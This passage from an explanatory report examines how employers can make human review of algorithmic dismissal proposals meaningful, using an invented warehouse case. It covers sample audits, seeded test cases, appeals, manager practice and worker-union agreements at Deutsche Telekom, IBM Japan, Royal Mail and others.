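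The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom, but they called the task "boring", "tiring" and "like a chore", and one said the work was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". Their biggest concern in the first workshop was that they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

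In week nine the researchers introduced six changes, drawing on *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an earlier study of how to make such work more satisfying. The tutors could use a filter to choose conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students, and read feedback on their own comments. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written. The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page. They remained unsure whether their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for the lack of a visible result.

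The study had no comparison group, the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and nobody measured whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. It is therefore evidence about how reviewing feels, and a dismissal review might feel very different because much more depends on it. But the complaint about not seeing results is easy to address. If Colin reports a dead scanner, someone can tell him when the company has replaced it and which warnings it has cancelled.

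The filter would transfer less well to dismissals. Tutors liked being able to pick the interesting conversations, but a manager who chose cases this way would neglect the dull ones, even though those workers could be innocent too.

The tutors also contradicted themselves. One realised he had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. The tutors asked for a common standard, but Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply one, because someone has to decide how the assistant should behave. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a similar problem for hiring software, where a developer and an employer may define fairness differently. Without an agreed right answer, a court can't easily establish that automation bias caused a reviewer's mistake.

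The warehouse has to set its own standard before it tests anyone. It should decide in writing whether time spent helping a colleague with a tipped pallet counts against a picker, or leave such cases out of the test.

### Auditing a sample

In an audit, someone from outside the review team reinvestigates a random sample of the cases a reviewer has decided. The sample has to include approvals, because errors the reviewer missed were approved. Reviewer A approves 962 proposals, of which 80 are wrong, so 100 randomly chosen approvals would contain about eight errors. The same number of Reviewer B's approvals would contain about three. Auditing some overrides too would show how often each reviewer rejects a proposal that was right.

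The auditor should also look at workers whom the software did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments under SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In the simulation, if AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 25. If AI flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to the warehouse. If unflagged pickers often have gaps as long as Dana's, the software may be treating similar workers differently.

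The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after the harm has occurred and does nothing for people whose cases nobody selects. The warehouse could reduce the first problem by auditing before a dismissal takes effect, which would also let the auditor speak to witnesses before they forget. To reduce the second, it could use each error it finds to look for others. If an audit finds that a dead scanner led to one dismissal, the company should reopen the files of everyone who used that scanner.

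### Seeded test cases

Audits are slow, and they find few errors when there are few to find. A seeded test case contains an error planted by the tester, who can see immediately whether the reviewer caught it. In airport security, software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells the screener straight away whether she spotted them. The EDPS recommends such test cases because people become less vigilant when errors are rare. It also cites research finding that experiencing a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias.

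Skilled people can do badly on such tests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were false statements or omissions. That is closer to Reviewer A's result than to Reviewer B's. Managers checking dismissals do different work, but an employer shouldn't assume that a qualified reviewer will notice most mistakes.

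The warehouse could build a test case by taking an old file in which a scanner had failed, changing the identifying details, and recording the fault in a test copy of the equipment log. This record must be somewhere a careful reviewer would look, because otherwise a reviewer could catch the error only by luck. The set also needs cases in which the proposal is right, to measure the reviewer's false-alarm rate.

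Small tests give imprecise results. Suppose a reviewer catches 10 of 50 seeded errors, or 20 per cent. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method). If another reviewer catches 35 of 50, the interval is about 56 to 81 per cent. Fifty cases are enough to distinguish these two reviewers, but not to rank two who catch 20 and 25 per cent. Even with 200 cases, the interval for a reviewer who caught 40 would be about 15 to 26 per cent.

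Reviewing 50 wrong proposals and 50 right ones, at 90 minutes each, would also take Reviewer B 150 hours. A company with ten reviewers could give each of them ten cases and combine the results. The combined figure would be less precise than one from 100 independent cases, because answers from the same reviewer tend to be similar. But this approach would test the procedure rather than one person, which makes it easier to protect reviewers from punishment.

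Seeded cases must never affect a real worker. Each needs an invented employee with no link to payroll, and software that blocks any letter or change to a personnel record. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the cases and remove them afterwards, including from any data the company uses to train a model. Putting a false accusation in a real picker's file would be unacceptable even if the tester planned to delete it the next day, because she could lose her job if the test went wrong.

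This rule limits who can take the test. A reviewer in a regional office may not realise that a picker is invented, but Colin knows everyone on his shift and would spot the fake. He could practise on invented files in a training session, but he would know he was being tested and would probably take more care than he does at the end of a shift. Audits of real decisions are a better way to test managers like him.

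The company should set a minimum result before it starts. In its guidance, the ICO asks employers to document target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances, and suggests going back to manual decisions if automated ones fall short. If the warehouse's reviewers catch only 20 per cent of seeded errors, the company should stop acting on the software's dismissal proposals until it has found out why, because at that rate 80 of every 100 wrongly accused workers would lose their jobs despite the review.

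## Keeping personal contact, appeals and worker participation

Suppose the warehouse gives its reviewers time, authority and outside records, and one of them finds the dead scanner and cancels Dana's dismissal. The target is still 100 items an hour, and 26 minutes spent on a colleague's pallet still count as idle time. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) divides algorithmic management into goal formation, data production and data usage. At Dana's site, somebody chose the target, and somebody decided that scanners would record gaps but not the reasons for them. The software then used the data to draft a warning. A reviewer who checks individual decisions can correct the warning, but she can't change the target or make it safe for pickers to stop and help.

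### Contact that no score has prompted

Managers can deliver evaluations in person, hold regular conversations unrelated to scores, and leave workers time to help and teach one another. Research on helping supports some of these practices better than others.

Granulo and colleagues recommend shared break rooms, team rotations and social events because regular contact seemed to keep workers helping one another in their logistics survey. They did not test any of these measures, and workplaces where people talk more may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers.

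The closest test of delivering decisions in person is discouraging, since involving a human manager did not restore the desire to help. Meeting in person is still worthwhile because it lets the worker respond. If Colin had sat down with Dana that same Tuesday, she would have remembered the pallet. He would also have needed the power to change the result, or he could only have told her what it was.

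If Colin talks to pickers only when their rate falls, they learn that a conversation with him means trouble, and they tell him as little as possible. Talking to each of 40 pickers for 15 minutes a month would take him ten hours. At Deutsche Telekom, the German telecoms company, employees can see their own performance data and choose whether to share it with their team leader, who may not ask for it (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025, *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*), so a team leader there has to open a conversation with something other than performance data.

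The calculation has to allow for time spent helping colleagues. Removing the 26 minutes would raise Dana's rate from 84 to 88. The site could instead exclude half an hour of every shift for helping and training, which would reduce picking time by at most about 5 per cent. Some pickers would claim help they never gave, but asking the colleague would expose most of them. Without such an allowance, a break room may not achieve much, because people who get on well at lunch still lower their own rates when they stop to help each other.

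### Keeping managers in practice

Conversations would also help Colin keep his judgement, as would deciding some cases without the software. Suppose the software drafts 200 warnings a year on his shift. The company could choose 20 of them at random, hide the rate and the draft, and give him only the picker's name and the date. He would have to ask the picker, her colleagues and the technician what happened, and then decide. A file containing all the facts would be worse training, because much of the skill is knowing whom to ask.

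Random selection gives new managers easy cases to learn from as well as hard ones. They might decide a randomly selected half of all warnings for the first few months.

Colin may judge badly on his own, and the pickers shouldn't suffer for his mistakes while he learns. Before a decision takes effect, he could compare it with the software's draft, and another manager could look into any case where the two differ. Someone should also tell him later which facts he missed.

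Twenty cases a year is a guess. The company could test it by giving such cases to half of its managers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches a year later.

### Dana's appeal, step by step

A worker can sometimes correct a mistake that every manager has missed. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), builds this into a policy blueprint with eight options. Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, would involve people at four points:

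| When | What the blueprint proposes | What it might have changed for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Consultation with worker representatives on buying, configuring and changing a system | Someone could have asked how the software treats scanner faults |
| During a decision | No dismissal without meaningful human involvement | Colin would have had to do more than click |
| After a decision | An explanation, a discussion with an authorised person, a review and a correction | She could have named the colleague she helped |
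| Every year | An assessment of the system's effects on working conditions | A cluster of warnings from one scanner might have come to light |

The blueprint would also ban employers from monitoring workers in places such as toilets, or monitoring their conversations with worker representatives. Employers could no longer use workers' consent to justify these systems. These are proposals for legislation, and the blueprint doesn't report a trial of the whole package.

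Adams-Prassl wants employers to give people notice of their automated management systems when they apply for a job, when they get an offer, and at least once a year afterwards. The notice must be concise, yet it has eleven items, including the weight of each input. A few lines attached to the October warning would be more useful to Dana. They would say that software drafted the warning, that her rate was 84 against a threshold of 90, when the three gaps occurred, and whom she can contact and by what date. The times matter most, because "14:10 to 14:36" could remind her of the pallet.

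Dana then asks for her scan log. Under the blueprint, her representative could also get the data in machine-readable form if she agreed. A representative who holds several pickers' logs might notice that five warnings that month involved the same scanner, which none of the five pickers could have seen from their own log.

Dana meets a named person who has the authority to correct the record. She can dispute the facts on file and add new ones. She tells them about the pallet and names the new colleague.

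The blueprint includes a right to human review but doesn't specify who should carry it out. Colin would be a poor choice because cancelling the warning would mean admitting his own mistake. A manager from another shift checks the fault log, telephones the colleague and takes out the 38 minutes. Dana's rate is now just over 90, so the manager cancels the warning and writes down why. When her rate falls short again five weeks later, the software has no earlier warning to count, so it doesn't propose dismissal.

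Now suppose the second manager receives only the software's summary. He divides 800 by 9.5, gets 84 and upholds the warning. The appeal has made Dana's position worse, because a later reviewer may take the two managers' agreement on file as corroboration.

*Language Needed to Protect UPS Drivers from Spy Technology*, published by TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters union, describes the firing of a driver at the American delivery company UPS. According to this account, he cut his lunch short so that he wouldn't miss deliveries to businesses, and managers fired him after they saw activity on his handheld device during the break. An appeal officer could confirm from the log that the device was active, but she would have to ask what he was doing to find out whether he had done anything wrong.

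Exceptions can remove a worker's protection against dismissal based on location data alone. According to TDU's *Technology & Discipline*, an earlier UPS contract required the company to corroborate such data before dismissing someone, unless it accused the person of dishonesty. A manager could describe many unexplained gaps as dishonest, and a worker accused of lying needs corroboration more than most.

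Bulgaria gives remote workers a legal right to this kind of appeal. If a worker asks in writing, the employer or a designated official must review the system's decision and report the final decision. Eurofound says no evaluation of the rule is available yet. Its summary of the rule includes no duty to look beyond the system's records, so an official might only repeat the division.

An appeals process also depends on people using it. Dana might not appeal, for the same reason that she kept quiet about her shoulder. Her representative could file the appeal for her, and the company could suspend the penalty until someone decides the appeal.

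### A say in what the system measures

Even if a picker wins an appeal, the next picker faces the same target. It is cheapest for workers to influence the measures before the employer buys the system, when a button for "helping a colleague" may require only a line in the contract instead of an expensive change later. Adams-Prassl cites the British telecoms company BT, which took input from its engineers when designing the software they would use for assigning repair jobs. BT got the savings it wanted, and the engineers could still influence their schedules and respond to unforeseen events.

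Workers may not discover a problem until they use the system, so they also need the right to renegotiate its use. In 2018 the Culinary Union, which represents over 60,000 casino workers in Las Vegas, negotiated with 34 resorts and won the right to bargain over new technology in the middle of a contract. One employer then introduced an app that set the order in which housekeepers cleaned their rooms, a choice they had always made themselves.

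The union asked for the app's data. A member's son wrote a program that searched it for housekeepers who had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed, and found hundreds of violations within a couple of months. Housekeepers also wrote down where the app sent them, used their notes to map its zigzag routes, and showed the maps to the developers during bargaining. The resulting agreement gave housekeepers back their discretion and made excessive workloads easier to spot. Doellgast and colleagues got this account from a union researcher, so the employer might tell it differently. The method would also suit a warehouse well. Pickers could record every dead scanner for a month and compare their notes with the idle minutes the software recorded.

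### What agreements have achieved

Deutsche Telekom has one of the most developed agreements. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has a legal right to help decide how an employer uses technology to monitor performance or behaviour. In October 2022 the company and its works council signed an "AI Manifesto". Haipeter (2024), who studied it through documents and interviews with council members, describes the main terms:

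- Only people may make personnel decisions that significantly affect employees.
- Employees whom a system's conclusions affect can ask for a review.
- The council learns early about a system's data sources and the plans for testing it.
- A joint group of experts helps to set standards for assessing risk.

The council sorts systems into five levels of risk. Systems at the lowest level need no new rules, and management needs the council's consent to introduce one at the highest. If a check finds a problem, the two sides renegotiate the relevant part of their existing agreement. Council members said they had rarely needed their veto. Haipeter also reports that the procedure lets management introduce systems faster, because the two sides no longer write a separate agreement for each one.

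A year after the signing, the company was still learning how to apply the rules, and Haipeter calls for more research on how they work in practice. Council members told Doellgast and colleagues that the company's agreements had improved health and safety, but the council members had negotiated those agreements themselves. Nearly 80 per cent of the workforce belonged to a union, a share few employers can match.

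In 2019, IBM Japan introduced software that assessed employees on 40 items for their salary reviews. A union asked which factors it used, the company refused to say, and in 2020 the union complained to Tokyo's labour relations commission. Under the 2024 settlement, IBM Japan must disclose how it uses AI in salary reviews and how the 40 items relate to its wage rules, and must negotiate if questions arise later. These terms let the union dispute the measures themselves, which an appeal against one low score would not allow.

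Agreements on workplace technology need to be enforced. Britain's Royal Mail agreed with the Communication Workers Union in 2020 to consult it while new technology was still at the concept stage, and to limit trials to 90 days. A 2021 agreement at its parcels subsidiary, Parcelforce, barred the use of driving data to discipline workers and gave union representatives the same training on the data as depot managers. In February 2023 a House of Commons committee asked about a chart in a Royal Mail delivery office that compared how many minutes individual postal workers had stood still. The chief executive, Simon Thompson, said the chart breached company policy and an agreement with the union.

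Thompson later told the committee that managers had used data from handheld devices in 16 conduct cases in three months, according to City AM's *Royal Mail tracked staff to see how fast they worked*. Staff testified that this was a daily practice. He compared the 16 cases with 3.6 million delivery rounds, but the total number of conduct cases would have been a more useful comparison. The Independent reports that the committee didn't believe such widespread errors could happen without at least indirect approval from management.

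The Swedish mining company Boliden relies less on managers' restraint to prevent misuse of location data. Its system for locating workers shows anonymous numbers, and in an emergency a union representative has to enter a password to reveal a name. A supervisor acting alone therefore couldn't chart which workers stood still.

Worker representatives also need to understand what they are negotiating. INCODING, a research project on algorithmic management, studied an industrial company and a delivery service in Germany and found that neither works council could analyse or shape the technology. The delivery service's council claimed that managers informally used the data to discipline people, which management denied. The logistics company Krzywdzinski studied had an agreement that stopped management from using its new system to cut jobs or raise targets, but workers had no continuing part in how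 the system was run. German works councils can bring in an outside AI expert, a right that would help representatives elsewhere.

### Delay, cost and unequal treatment

Employers reasonably worry about delay. A retailer that needs new rota software before Christmas can't wait five years, as the union at IBM Japan did. But that dispute continued after the company refused to disclose anything, and Deutsche Telekom's standing procedure saved time. Employers can also agree on deadlines, such as 90 days for a trial and ten working days for an appeal. If the software correctly reports that a picker skipped a safety check, the company can give her other work in the meantime.

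The cost of appeals depends on how many workers appeal. In the invented warehouse chain, Reviewer A approved 962 dismissals, 80 of them wrongly. If 240 of those workers appealed and each appeal took two hours at $40 an hour, the company would spend $19,200. If the appeals reversed 40 of the wrongful dismissals, that would be $480 per reversal. The company could spend the same amount and reverse none if the second reviewers saw only the scanner's figures.

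Consultation can also expose trade secrets. *People Powered Technology* (2022), a guide from the TUC, the British union federation, advises negotiators to expect concerns about intellectual property and breaching contracts with suppliers. Adams-Prassl would let employers remove confidential details from the public version of the yearly assessment, but representatives and regulators would receive the full text under confidentiality rules. The warehouse could also refuse to buy software whose supplier forbids such disclosure.

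Some employers object to regulating algorithmic systems at all. *The ILO debate on algorithmic management will define worker rights*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the employers' group at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, argued in June 2025 that such rules would be "mission creep". That debate concerned platform work and the agency's mandate, so it has little bearing on an agreement between an employer and its own staff.

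Unequal treatment is the hardest problem. Appeal officers may disagree about whether to excuse a sore shoulder, and a picker may lose his job because he is too shy to argue his case well. Representatives can speak for people who struggle to speak for themselves. The company can also circulate anonymous summaries of past appeals and apply each new exception to everyone with the same facts, including those who never appealed. If Dana wins her appeal because of the scanner, the company should also cancel the warnings of the other four pickers who used it. Sore shoulder cases will remain harder to treat consistently, because two officers can hear the same account of pain and disagree about how much work it prevented.
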